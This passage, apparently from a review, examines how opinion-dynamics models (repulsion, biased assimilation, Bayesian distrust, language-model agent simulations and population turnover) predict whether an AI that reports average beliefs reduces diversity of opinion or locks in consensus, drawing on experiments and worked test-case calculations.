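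The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits the beliefs of one's group. Kahan argues that this can be in a person's own interest. One person's mistake about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but someone who disagrees with their group about it can lose the trust of friends and colleagues.

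Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, showed Americans a small table of results. Some read that it came from a skin cream trial, and others that it concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In the handgun version, people interpreted the numbers correctly more often when the result suited their political side.

In a model, identity-protective updating makes *w* depend on which side the AI appears to be on. Suppose the groups at 0.7 and 0.9 think the AI belongs to the other side and reject it, while everyone else accepts it. The AI still learns from the whole population. As the lower groups move towards the average, the average rises, from 0.5 to 0.67 after ten rounds. Everyone who listens to the AI eventually ends at 0.8, the average opinion of the people who reject it.

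The result changes if the people who reject the AI also disappear from its training data. The AI then reports the average belief of its remaining users, 0.3, and they all settle there. The population stays divided between 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, but the AI now represents only one side. A model of identity-protective updating therefore needs an assumption about whose data the company keeps collecting.

If the two upper groups stay in the data but move away from the AI (*w* = −1), both end up at the extreme value of 1. This pulls the average up, so the AI draws everyone else into consensus at 1.

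### Repulsion in the test case

Most repulsion models make *w* depend on the distance between views. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (Chuang and Rogers, 2023) describes a rule by Jager and Amblard with two thresholds. Views within the first threshold attract, views beyond the second repel, and views in between have no effect.

With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.35, the AI's report of 0.5 repels the groups at 0.1 and 0.9, which move to 0.02 and 0.98 in the first round and reach 0 and 1 in the second. The three middle groups merge at 0.5, as they did under bounded confidence. The population ends with 20% at 0, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 1. Variance peaks at 0.107 in the second round and settles at 0.100, or 125% of its starting value.

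Under the rules in the earlier sections, an AI that reports the average can't increase the variance of people's beliefs. If people either stay put or move part of the way towards the average, their average squared distance from it can't rise. Such an AI can increase the variance only if some people move away from its report.

The increase in variance depends on the distance at which repulsion begins. If this second threshold is 0.41 instead of 0.35, the AI repels nobody, and the variance falls as it did under bounded confidence. If opinions start evenly spread over the whole scale, the AI increases the variance only when repulsion begins below a distance of about 0.39.

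Even then, the AI may leave people less divided than conversation would. Suppose that, instead of consulting the AI, people divide the same weight of 0.2 among a cross-section of the population. Within five rounds, 40% are at each end of the scale, and the variance is 0.20. The remaining 20% stay at 0.5 only because the groups at the two ends repel them equally. Under repulsion, conversation exposes people to views that drive them apart, although it helped them agree under bounded confidence.

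### Moving away without reacting against the source

People can also move away from a balanced answer because they give more weight to the half they like. Starnini and colleagues describe a formula for this biased assimilation, proposed by Dandekar and colleagues in 2013. With the weights of the test case it becomes:

*x*(t+1) = [0.8*x* + 0.2*x*ᵇ*a*] / [0.8 + 0.2*x*ᵇ*a* + 0.2(1 − *x*)ᵇ(1 − *a*)]

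Here *x* and *a* are the current values and *b* is the strength of the bias. At *b* = 0 the formula is simple averaging. Suppose *b* is 2 and someone at 0.7 reads an AI answer of 0.5, which supports both sides equally. They multiply the support for their side by 0.49 and the support for the other side by 0.09, so the balanced answer seems 84% in their favour and they move to 0.71.

If this continues in the test case, 40% of people end at each extreme and the variance rises to 0.20, twice the final value under the repulsion rule above. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A one-sided answer would attract someone who follows the repulsion rule if it fell within their range of tolerance. Under biased assimilation, a balanced answer causes the problem because both sides can find support for their views in it.

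The prediction has little support so far. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tested simulated populations of language models under a strong biased-assimilation condition, and none of them polarized. In one model's population, disagreement persisted but did not grow.

### Models that predict polarization

Repulsion can reverse the predicted effect of contact between groups. Flache and Macy (2011), in *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, simulated tightly knit groups with a few links between them. Extra links helped the population agree when people could only pull each other's opinions closer, but even a few extra links could polarize it when people could also push each other's opinions away.

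Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest (2021), in *Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes*, studied a rule with a single threshold, called tolerance. Two people are more likely to interact if their opinions are close. When they interact, a person moves a quarter of the distance towards the other if the gap is within their tolerance, and the same distance away if it isn't. The simulations had 100 people, whose opinions started in a bell curve around 0.5.

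At a tolerance of 0.25, about 80 people first gathered near the centre, with about ten at each extreme. The extremists then gradually pushed the moderates out, often towards the opposite end, until everyone was at 0 or 1. This would take about 70 years if each person had one chance to interact per day. At a tolerance of 0.35, about 90 people gathered in the centre and stayed there, and at 0.55 or above, everyone converged. Someone who studied the population with a tolerance of 0.25 for only the first few years would see most people becoming more moderate.

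When tolerance was low (0.3), moderate views persisted if people rarely met those with very different views, but disappeared quickly if they met them more often. Axelrod and colleagues also report similar results when a smoothly rising chance of repulsion replaces the sharp threshold. The prediction therefore depends less on a sharp threshold than that of bounded confidence, where smoothing the cut-off removed the permanent clusters.

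A weak attachment to initial opinions changes the outcome much more. When people had a 1% chance at each step of moving towards their initial opinion instead of interacting, polarization roughly halved. When the chance was 4% or more, polarization stayed near its low starting level. So a model that predicts extreme polarization from repulsion also assumes that almost nothing pulls people back to their initial opinions.

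Repulsion between people can also increase the influence of an outside source. Starnini and colleagues describe a bounded-confidence model by Martins and colleagues (2010) in which some links between people are repulsive. The whole population eventually adopts the position of an external signal, even when the confidence bound is small. One possible reason is that repulsion keeps people's opinions shifting until they are close enough to the signal to be influenced by it. An AI with a fixed opinion could act as this signal.

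Some recent models include both repulsion and AI, but the AI has a different role. *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) uses language models to write the messages of simulated users and builds a backfire effect into the formula for their opinions. If such a simulation polarizes, the built-in effect may be the cause, so the result isn't independent evidence that people react this way.

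### Do people move away from opposed views?

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested the assumption in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. In the first experiment, 89 sociology students in the Netherlands rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw another person's opinion on one issue at a time, with no other information about that person, and rated the issue again. Across 617 exposures, students moved farther towards the other person the more they disagreed, by roughly a third of a point for each extra point of distance. They moved away mainly when the two opinions were already almost the same, which left hardly any room to move closer.

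The second experiment, which covered 850 exchanges among 100 students, tested whether dislike causes repulsion. In one condition, students learned whether their partner had betrayed them in a cooperation game, had sent them an insulting message or studied a different subject. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it, compared with 7.4% in the control condition, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both conditions, about a third moved closer.

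The data don't show rejection at large distances either. In the second experiment, 75% of students kept their opinion when it was among the quarter closest to their partner's. At larger distances about 51% kept theirs, and that share didn't rise as disagreement grew.

These experiments are strong evidence against automatic repulsion from distant opinions, but weaker evidence about repulsion from hated opponents. Participants in the dislike condition rated their partners 57 out of 100 on average, above the neutral point of 50 and close to the 60 in the control condition. Takács and colleagues also deliberately left out group identities, so the experiments didn't test identity-protective updating.

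*Polarization on Social Media* looked for stronger disagreement by recruiting politically interested Dutch Facebook users. In its first study, participants read arguments about development aid and tax deals with multinational companies. The estimated response was:

*x*(t+1) = *x*(t) + (0.209 − 0.259*d*) [*a*(t) − *x*(t)]

Influence turns negative when the distance *d* exceeds about 0.8, or 80% of the scale. In a survey one week later, the threshold was 73%. This is weak evidence for repulsion, because the formula fitted the data no better than one without the distance term. In a second study, with arguments written by other participants, opinion changes were indistinguishable from those in a control group.

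In the test case, the AI reports 0.5, so it is never more than 0.5 away from anyone. If people follow the estimated formula, that distance is too small to make anyone move away from the AI, and the variance falls from 0.08 to 0.003 in ten rounds. The thresholds that produced polarization above are less than half the measured ones. Only an AI that reports an opinion near one end of the scale could repel people at the other end.

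The wording of an argument had a clearer effect than its distance from the reader's position. The first study phrased some arguments in terms of fairness and harm, which tend to appeal to the left, and others in terms of loyalty, authority and purity, which tend to appeal to the right. The fitted model implies that strongly right-wing readers moved away from arguments phrased in terms of fairness and harm, even when they already agreed with the conclusion. But a week later, adding wording to the model no longer improved it.

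Studies of factual corrections show a similar pattern. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported that correcting a political misperception could strengthen it, which became known as the backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no backlash in three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty.

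The main evidence on the other side is a field experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018), who paid Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reshared messages from the opposing political side. Republicans became more conservative, while the shift among Democrats was too small to distinguish from zero. Unlike the corrections, the messages continued for weeks and came from recognizable political opponents, and both differences could matter. A modeller could therefore justify some repulsion from a persistent, openly partisan source, but not from every AI answer that someone disagrees with.

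### Distrust or motivated reasoning?

Someone who dismisses an AI's answer may be protecting their identity, or may have an honest reason to doubt the AI. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and Bob thinks it is 20% likely. Both think there is a 50% chance that the AI is well informed. It is right 90% of the time if it is well informed and 50% of the time otherwise. The AI answers that the claim is false.

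By Bayes' theorem, Ann's confidence that the AI is well informed drops to 34%, while Bob's rises to 60%. Ann now gives the claim a probability of 63%, and Bob gives it 10%. Each trusts the AI more if it agrees with them, although neither wants to reach a particular conclusion. If Ann instead believed that the AI was right only 40% of the time on this subject, its answer would raise her probability for the claim from 80% to 86%. Bayesian updating can therefore produce discounting, rejection and repulsion.

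Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argue that many experiments can't separate motives from prior beliefs, because members of different parties differ in both. Changing only a source's label doesn't solve the problem. Attributing the same answer to "a conservative AI" or "a liberal AI" changes both what the answer means for the reader's group and how accurate the reader expects it to be.

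*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) avoids this confusion. Participants first estimated a politically sensitive quantity, giving a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the truth was higher, or that it was lower, and judged whether its source was reliable. A Bayesian learns nothing about the source from such a message, since both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. Participants still trusted messages more when they suited their political side, which is evidence of motivated reasoning.

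The distinction affects what a model of the loop predicts. A Bayesian who distrusts an AI should come to trust it after seeing it answer many checkable questions correctly, so *w* would rise over time. If someone is protecting their identity, however, a good record on neutral questions might not change how much they trust the AI on the issues that divide the groups.

### Does an AI belong to a political side?

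Identity-protective updating applies to an AI only if people connect it with a group. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most of the models as leaning left. But people can notice a slant without treating the chatbot as a member of the opposing group, just as they can find a newspaper biased and still believe its reporting.

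People's reactions to an AI may also depend on the setting. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, 122 people used a simulated social network populated by AI agents. When the discussion was polarized, participants perceived more emotion and group identity in it. A chatbot that seems neutral in a private conversation might therefore seem partisan in a heated public thread.

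Researchers could test this by using Thaler's design with an AI as the source. If people trusted the AI equally whichever side its answer favoured, a modeller could represent their resistance as ordinary distrust. If they trusted it more when it favoured their own side, *w* would need to depend on whether the answer favours their side.

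## Using language models as simulated people

Some modellers replace the formulas described so far with language models that play the people. These simulated people, called agents, read and write ordinary sentences, so a simulation can include arguments and qualifications that a single number leaves out. The updating rule is then whatever the language model does when it restates an agent's opinion. This rule is still an assumption, but the modeller never writes it down.

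### From persona to score

Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, followed a typical procedure with 30 agents:

1. Persona: each agent gets an age band, an occupation, a location, a news habit and a writing style.
2. Starting view: the researchers draw an attitude for each agent and put it into words, such as "you are sceptical of this claim". The agent then writes a short opinion that expresses it.
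3. Message: the agent reads the current opinions of the four agents it follows. In a model of the human-AI loop, it would read an AI's answer.
4. Restated view: the language model rewrites the agent's opinion, given the persona, the agent's first and current opinions, and the messages.
5. Scoring: a different language model converts each written opinion into a number, here from −1 to 1.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat every round. The researchers have to assign the starting attitudes because the agents have almost none of their own. In a pilot where agents chose their own opening opinions, they all hedged, and every opinion scored 0.00.

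Some simulations replace step 4, which contains the hidden rule, with an equation. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (Reji, 2026) uses Mistral 7B to write posts for 100 agents over the 15 days after an anti-immigration march in Dublin. A second call to the model scores each post, but an explicit formula then updates each agent's attitude, so the formula still largely determines how attitudes spread.

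Researchers can also measure the hidden rule directly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model that it had answered yes or no to a question and that some of its ten peers had answered the opposite. They then asked for a final answer, 30 times for each combination. The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve as the share of disagreeing peers grew. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini switched even when a minority did. The threshold also differed between switching from yes to no and from no to yes. If everyone could see everyone else's answer, a population split 60 to 40 would largely stay split under Gemini's rule but not under GPT-4o-mini's.

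### One hundred agents and an authority

Qiu and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind alongside their Bayesian model of lock-in. GPT-4.1-nano played 100 agents with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for younger generations. In each of 200 rounds, the agents consulted an "authority" and then restated their opinions in fewer than ten words. The instructions described the authority as an expert and specified how much the agents should trust it, but GPT-4.1-nano also played the authority, which learned the group's opinions only from the agents' statements. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed each statement on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions found in the forum posts.

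The agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs and from different starting distributions. One topic was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would be remembered as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. The average opinion on it rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9.

The simulation produces diversity loss, but it doesn't test for lock-in, because the agents never receive new evidence. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence. The authority isn't retrained either, and instead reads the agents' opinions in its instructions.

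### What pushes the agents to an extreme?

In the test case, if the AI reports the average belief and agents update by simple averaging, the average stays at 0.5 and everyone converges to it. Either the simulated authority must therefore have reported something other than the average, or the agents must have updated differently. The published instructions suggest both. Qiu and colleagues told the authority to "choose one belief (out of all existing beliefs)", which is a selection, not an average. They also told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex.

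Selection alone has a modest effect in the test case. If the AI reports the current opinion of one randomly chosen person and everyone gives it the usual weight of 0.2, the range of opinions shrinks as fast as before, but the final consensus varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.09 around 0.5. Few runs would end near 0.1 or 0.9 unless people gave the report a weight close to 1.

Forcing the AI to take a side has a much larger effect. Suppose it reports 0.9 when the average belief is above 0.5 and 0.1 when the average is below. An average that starts at 0.51 then rises to 0.86 after ten rounds and approaches 0.9. People end up nearly unanimous at an extreme, as in the simulation, even though the average started only 0.01 above the midpoint and they still respond to the AI by simple averaging. An instruction to be unambiguous could have the same effect.

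Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1-nano tends towards one side of each topic. In one published exchange, an agent who thinks that Ginsburg's pride damaged her legacy consults the authority, which answers that her decision "reflected her resilience and dedication". That statement isn't in the list of beliefs the authority was supposed to choose from. Running the same topic with opposite starting majorities would help separate the two explanations. The forced choice would be the likelier cause if the end point changed sides with the majority, and the model's own tendency would be likelier if it didn't.

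### Drift towards the model's own position

Other studies have found such tendencies in many models. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had networks of 30 agents discuss climate change, gun control and vaccines. They then fitted several equations to the agents' opinions. The most useful addition to the averaging rules was a pull towards a single opinion *b*, shared by all agents:

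next opinion = λ_self × current opinion + λ_neigh × neighbours' average + λ₀ × first opinion + λ_b × *b*

The four weights add up to 1. Including *b* reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%, though it didn't help for Gemma 3 on climate change. The weight on *b* was between 0.17 and 0.37, while the weight on an agent's first opinion never exceeded 0.04. Anchored averaging therefore fitted no better than simple averaging, even though the instructions kept reminding agents of their assigned opinions.

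The fitted weights can be applied to the test case, in which each person hears a cross-section of the others and has no AI to consult. The table gives the average opinion the population would settle at, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The calculation leaves out a small adjustment for like-minded neighbours, which barely affected the fit.

| Model playing the people | Climate change | Gun control | Vaccines |
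|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Both averaging rules would give 0.50 in every cell. With Llama 3.1 on gun control, all five groups end up between 0.83 and 0.92, although the agents give their neighbours' opinions a weight of only 0.004. Someone who saw only the opinions over time might conclude that discussion had produced an extreme consensus, even though the agents had hardly influenced each other. Probine and colleagues caution that *b* may reflect the instructions or the way they scored the posts, as well as the model's position.

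Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) tested this more directly in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 topics for five rounds, using six models and every combination of five starting opinions. Most pairs moved towards a shared end point, usually within the first round. This end point was often close to the answer the model gave without an assigned opinion. In all six models, the pull towards it explained more of the movement than any other single factor. The other agent's influence tended to be stronger than this pull in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, the two most capable models, but these were the models whose opinions moved least.

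The researchers then trained versions of the model Mixtral on Telegram messages that expressed different levels of agreement about climate change. The end points shifted in line with the training, which is good evidence that they come from the model and not from the discussion.

A pull of this kind can even move agents outside the range of their starting opinions, which neither averaging rule allows. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had groups of three agents diagnose diseases from lists of symptoms. When Llama 3.1 70B played the agents, they often came to give the correct disease a higher probability than any of them had at the start. An equation with a hidden internal belief for each agent explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes in new runs, compared with about 5% for simple or anchored averaging. For gpt-oss-20b, adding the hidden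 belief made the predictions worse than those of the averaging rules.

### Changing the model, the network and the personas

The simplest check is to repeat a simulation with another language model. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran the same networks of 100 agents with Llama 3.2 3B and with Gemma 3 4B. The agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half started strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. An agent who accepted an argument moved one step towards the other agent on a seven-point scale, and one who rejected it moved one step away, so the researchers built repulsion into the scoring.

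The Llama agents shifted towards agreement unless the network linked only agents who started on the same side. The Gemma agents stayed split about evenly for 100 rounds on every network. They began to shift only when the prompt also included the distribution of opinions among their neighbours. Simulations with the same network and starting opinions can therefore predict lasting polarization or a shift to one side, depending on the model and on whether the prompt includes that distribution.

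The network also affects which opinion becomes most common, at least for some models. When 90% of the Llama agents started out strongly disagreeing and the network linked only opponents, "agree" still became the most common opinion. When the network linked only like-minded agents, strong disagreement remained the most common.

Testing a single model can also make a familiar rule look well supported. The 2026 study *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* used a neutral topic to limit the influence of prior knowledge. Both averaging rules fit groups of DeepSeek V3 agents almost perfectly, Qwen2.5 agents moderately well and Mistral Large agents worst. A test of DeepSeek V3 alone might have suggested that language models in general update their opinions by averaging.

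The personas given to simulated people affect how varied their opinions are. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of 100 agents and varied the agents' personality traits. Populations with more varied personalities kept a wider range of opinions but were less divided into camps. Uniform populations tended to become echo chambers with a broad consensus. A modeller who gives all the agents similar personas may therefore find a loss of diversity that the AI did not cause.

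### Measuring drift and reversing the question

To find out how much an AI or a campaign changes opinions, modellers need a run without it. Nasim and Fay simulated two opposing campaigns about a claim and compared them with runs with the same agents and network but no campaigns. Even without campaigns, the average opinion moved by between −0.15 and +0.15 on their scale from −1 to 1. It fell for the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and rose for the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. On the MMR claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the change they saw with both campaigns active. The variance of opinions also fell by 29% to 45% on every topic.

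Those agents still talked to each other, so the comparison isolates the effect of the campaigns but not the effect of conversation. A run in which agents repeatedly restate their opinions without reading anything would show how much the model drifts by itself. A modeller studying the human-AI loop would want to compare it with a run without the AI and a run without any messages.

Checking the messages is just as important. Nasim and Fay found that 97% of the messages from the campaign assigned to support the MMR claim argued that it was false. Without this check, the result would have looked like a failed campaign for the claim, even though both sides had argued against it.

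Reversing a statement shows whether an agent tends to agree regardless of the statement's content. Suppose an agent's agreement is 0.8 with "climate change is an important issue to address" and 0.5 with "climate change is not an important issue to address". Consistent answers would add up to 1, but these add up to 1.3. If the tendency to agree affects both answers equally, it adds 0.15 to each, and the agent's opinion is 0.65. When Brockers and colleagues reversed their statements, they found a strong tendency to agree in Llama 3.1 8B, a tendency to disagree in Qwen2.5 7B, and almost none in GPT-4o-mini or Grok 4.1 Fast.

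### Comparing agents with human groups

These checks can show that a result depends on the language model, but testing whether the agents behave like people requires human data. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected discussions on 107 topics among 2,788 people in the United States, in groups of four. Participants rated their opinions privately, exchanged posts and chats with each of the other three members, and then rated their opinions again. The researchers gave language models each participant's background, first opinion and first post, and had the models simulate the rest of the discussion.

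Without further training, the simulated groups converged much more than the human groups. Training three smaller models on the human discussions reduced this difference, even on topics not included in the training, but the simulated opinions still changed differently from people's in some ways. Simulations that use agents without this training are therefore likely to overstate diversity loss, whatever role the AI plays. The human sessions lasted no more than half an hour, so even a model that matched them closely could be wrong about what happens over 200 rounds.

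*Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024) also found measurable differences between agents and people in debates that aimed at consensus. People judged the agents to be less convincing and less confident than other people.

### What agent simulations add to equations

Simulated conversations can reveal effects that a modeller didn't think to put into an equation, such as a campaign that argues against its own side. They also show how much a conclusion depends on the updating rule. Nasim and Fay repeated their campaigns, with the same networks, starting attitudes and message deliveries, on a population that followed a bounded-confidence rule. There, the best choice for both campaigns was to spend their budgets late. With language-model agents, no pair of schedules was stable, because one side could always do better by changing its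 timing. The comparison doesn't show which population is more like a human one.

Simulating more agents with the same model reduces random variation but doesn't remove the bias they all inherit from it. Most of the models in these studies are small or several generations old, and newer ones may have different biases.

Varying agent simulations also takes a lot of computation. If each of 100 agents needs one call per round to consult the authority and another to restate its opinion, 200 rounds take 40,000 calls for one topic, not counting scoring. An ordinary computer can run the test case thousands of times in seconds. One compromise is to fit an equation to a limited number of agent simulations, as Probine and colleagues did, and then vary the equation. But the fitted weights describe the language model, so a modeller would still need human data to justify using them for people.

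## Letting people enter and leave

Nearly all the models described so far are closed, meaning they follow the same people forever. In real societies and on real platforms, people die, emigrate or delete their accounts, and others are born, arrive or sign up. This turnover matters for predictions of diversity loss and lock-in because newcomers may bring views that the loop has not yet shaped.

Modellers let people enter or leave a population in three ways. With replacement, a newcomer takes the place of each person who leaves, so the population stays the same size. With growth, people join and nobody leaves. With age structure, each person has an age, which can determine when they leave and how much they influence others.

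### Replacement in the test case

Suppose each round of the test case has two steps. First, everyone gives the AI's report a weight of *b* = 0.2, which multiplies the variance by (1 − *b*)² = 0.64. Then newcomers replace a randomly chosen share *r* of the population. Their opinions have the original average of 0.5 and the original variance *V*₀ = 0.08. Since both groups have the same average, the new variance is a weighted average of their variances:

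*V*(t+1) = *r* *V*₀ + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)² *V*(t)

Setting *V*(t+1) equal to *V*(t) gives the level at which the variance settles:

*V* = *r* *V*₀ / [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)²]

With 2% turnover per round, about 5% of the original variance remains, and with 20% turnover, 41% remains, compared with zero in a closed population. At each turnover rate, the variance reaches the same level from any starting point, even full agreement. These figures are for just after the newcomers arrive, and the variance is about a third lower just before.

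People who arrive together still converge as fast as they would in a closed population. The population stays diverse only because it always includes recent arrivals.

The table shows how much of the original variance remains under four rules, with the same settings as in earlier sections.

| Rule | Closed | 2% turnover | 20% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0% | 5% | 41% |
| Anchored averaging | 25% | 28% | 51% |
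| Bounded confidence (bound 0.25) | 80% | 81% | 88% |
| Repulsion (thresholds 0.25 and 0.35) | 125% | 125% | 123% |

Turnover moves every result towards 100%, so it slightly reduces the variance under repulsion. It also makes the results depend more on how quickly people update. If people under anchored averaging put half the weight on their first opinion and half on the AI, they settle in one round. The variance without turnover stays at 25%, but the variance with 20% turnover falls from 51% to 40%, because only the latest arrivals have not yet settled.

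### A consensus that moves

*Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community* (Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues, 2007) simulated people who met in pairs and compromised, depending on their affinity for each other. At regular intervals, newcomers with random opinions replaced a few people. Without this turnover, everyone came to agree on an opinion of 0.5. With it, opinions stayed spread around 0.5, and the spread was wider when turnover was faster.

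The same researchers extended this work in *Birth and Death in a Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model* (2008). For a version in which anyone can influence anyone, they derived a formula for the variance that has the same form as the one above and closely matched their simulations. In the full model, turnover meant that people had to mix more with those unlike themselves to form a single cluster instead of several.

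Carletti and colleagues also started a population in full agreement at 0.1. That agreement would have lasted forever in a closed population, but with turnover the whole cluster moved to 0.5, the newcomers' average opinion. The same happens in the test case, where each round closes a share *r* of the gap between the population's average and the newcomers' average. At 2% turnover, half the gap is gone after 34 rounds and 90% after 114. Slow turnover therefore preserves little diversity, but it can eventually replace one consensus with another.

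Newcomers also limit the influence of an AI with a fixed opinion. An AI that always reports 0.9 brings a closed population to 0.9 under simple averaging. If newcomers average 0.5, the population's average settles at 0.86 with 2% turnover and at 0.68 with 20%.

Turnover can prevent the Bayesian lock-in that Qiu and colleagues describe, but only near the threshold. With 100 people and a mutual trust of 0.11, the precision that people pass to the AI returns to them multiplied by 1.21. If newcomers who haven't heard the AI replace a share *r* of the population before the AI next pools beliefs, this factor becomes 1.21(1 − *r*). It drops below the lock-in threshold of 1 when turnover exceeds about 17% per round. With a million people and the same trust, turnover would have to exceed 99.99%.

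### Groups that outlive their members

Under bounded confidence, clusters eventually merge if people sometimes listen to views beyond the bound, but random changes of opinion can keep the clusters apart. In *Opinion groups formation and dynamics*, Grauwin and Jensen (2012) interpreted these changes as turnover, in which one person leaves and another arrives with a random opinion. They combined turnover with a gradual cut-off in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model.

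Very slow turnover let all the groups merge, while very fast turnover prevented groups from forming. At intermediate rates, groups persisted even though their members kept changing. In one example, people stayed for an average of about 1,000 rounds, and the groups lasted much longer. The number of groups depended on whether turnover replenished them faster than they merged. Grauwin and Jensen warn that the analogy with real social groups may be misleading, because numbers between 0 and 1 are not much like actual opinions.

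Population growth can create new opinion groups as well as sustain old ones. In *Bounded confidence model on growing populations*, Gandica and Deffuant (2024) kept adding people with random opinions to a population that followed the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule. Small secondary clusters formed consistently between or beyond the main ones. In a population of fixed size, such clusters appeared only erratically and contained very few people.

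The extra clusters formed because some newcomers held opinions out of reach of every main cluster, so nobody drew them in and they accumulated. Gandica and Deffuant also replaced the sharp cut-off with an influence that fades smoothly to zero at the bound. Secondary clusters then almost disappeared from fixed populations but still formed in growing ones, though there were fewer of them. This suggests that the secondary clusters in growing populations are not just an artifact of the cut-off.

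### Growth and ageing

Whether growth preserves diversity of opinion depends on the newcomers' share of the population. Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, studied people who meet in random pairs and adopt the average of their two opinions. If arrivals increase in proportion to the population, the variance of opinions settles at a fixed fraction of the variance among newcomers. If arrivals continue at a constant rate, newcomers become a smaller share of the population and the variance falls to zero.

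In the test case, growth of 25% per round has the same effect as 20% replacement, because either way a fifth of the population is new each round. If 20 people per round join a population that starts at 1,000, the latest 20 make up only 0.7% of it after 100 rounds, and about 1.8% of the original variance remains.

The timing of arrivals also matters. Hendrickx and Martin compared a population that gained a member every five conversations on average with one whose members were all present from the start. After the same total number of conversations, about 17% of the variance remained in the large growing population, but only 0.7% remained in the fixed one.

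Later work covers other kinds of open population. *Opinion dynamics for an increasing population of agents* (2025) also finds that the long-run outcome depends on the growth rate and on the newcomers' opinions. It leaves combining births and deaths as an open problem, partly because modellers have to decide whom to remove. *Consensus on Open Multi-Agent Systems Over Graphs Sampled from Graphons* (2025) gives an upper bound on long-run disagreement when people enter and leave random networks, which limits how much disagreement can remain but doesn't guarantee that any will.

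Random replacement also lets a few people stay for a very long time. If everyone in the test case instead stays for exactly five rounds, turnover is still 20%, but people have been present for less time on average, and 50% of the original variance remains instead of 41%. At 2% turnover, fixing the length of stay raises the remaining variance only from 5.4% to 5.6%.

*Opinion Dynamics with Continuous Age Structure* (Nugent, Gomes and Wolfram, 2025) studies a bounded-confidence model in which everyone has the same lifespan. On an opinion scale from 0 to 1, a confidence bound of about 0.25 produces two stable clusters, because each newcomer joins the nearer one. At about 0.29, the two clusters merge, but the combined cluster cannot attract newcomers at the edges of the scale. New clusters form there and later merge, and the cycle repeats. A researcher who observed this population only once might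 see consensus or polarization, depending on when they looked.

Turnover doesn't always erase the effects of history, either. In another example, newcomers arrived already divided into two camps. When people aged slowly relative to the speed of opinion change, the model had two steady states. People could stay in their camps for life or join a single cluster as they grew older, and the starting conditions affected which happened. With fast ageing, the model had only the divided state.

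### Newcomers taught by the AI

So far, we have assumed that newcomers form their first opinions independently of the AI. This is unrealistic if children learn from chatbots at school or new users ask an AI about a topic before discussing it with other people. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) raises the possibility that language models will preserve present-day norms and biases by reproducing them worldwide and shaping the data that later models learn from. The paper leaves open how language models will affect cultural diversity.

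Suppose newcomers give the AI's report a weight of *c* while they form their first opinions. They then arrive with a variance of (1 − *c*)²*V*₀, and the formula becomes:

*V* = *r* (1 − *c*)² *V*₀ / [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)²]

The AI also draws newcomers towards the existing consensus, so each round closes only a share *r*(1 − *c*) of the gap between the population's average and the average that newcomers would have had without the AI. The last column of the table shows how long it takes to close half of this gap.

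| Weight *c* on the AI before arrival | Variance remaining, 20% turnover | Variance remaining, 2% turnover | Rounds to close half the gap, 2% turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 5.4% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.3% | 69 |
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 346 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | Never |

At *c* = 1, the result is the same as for a closed population, even though people keep entering and leaving. All the newcomers arrive with the AI's answer, so diversity disappears and the consensus never changes.

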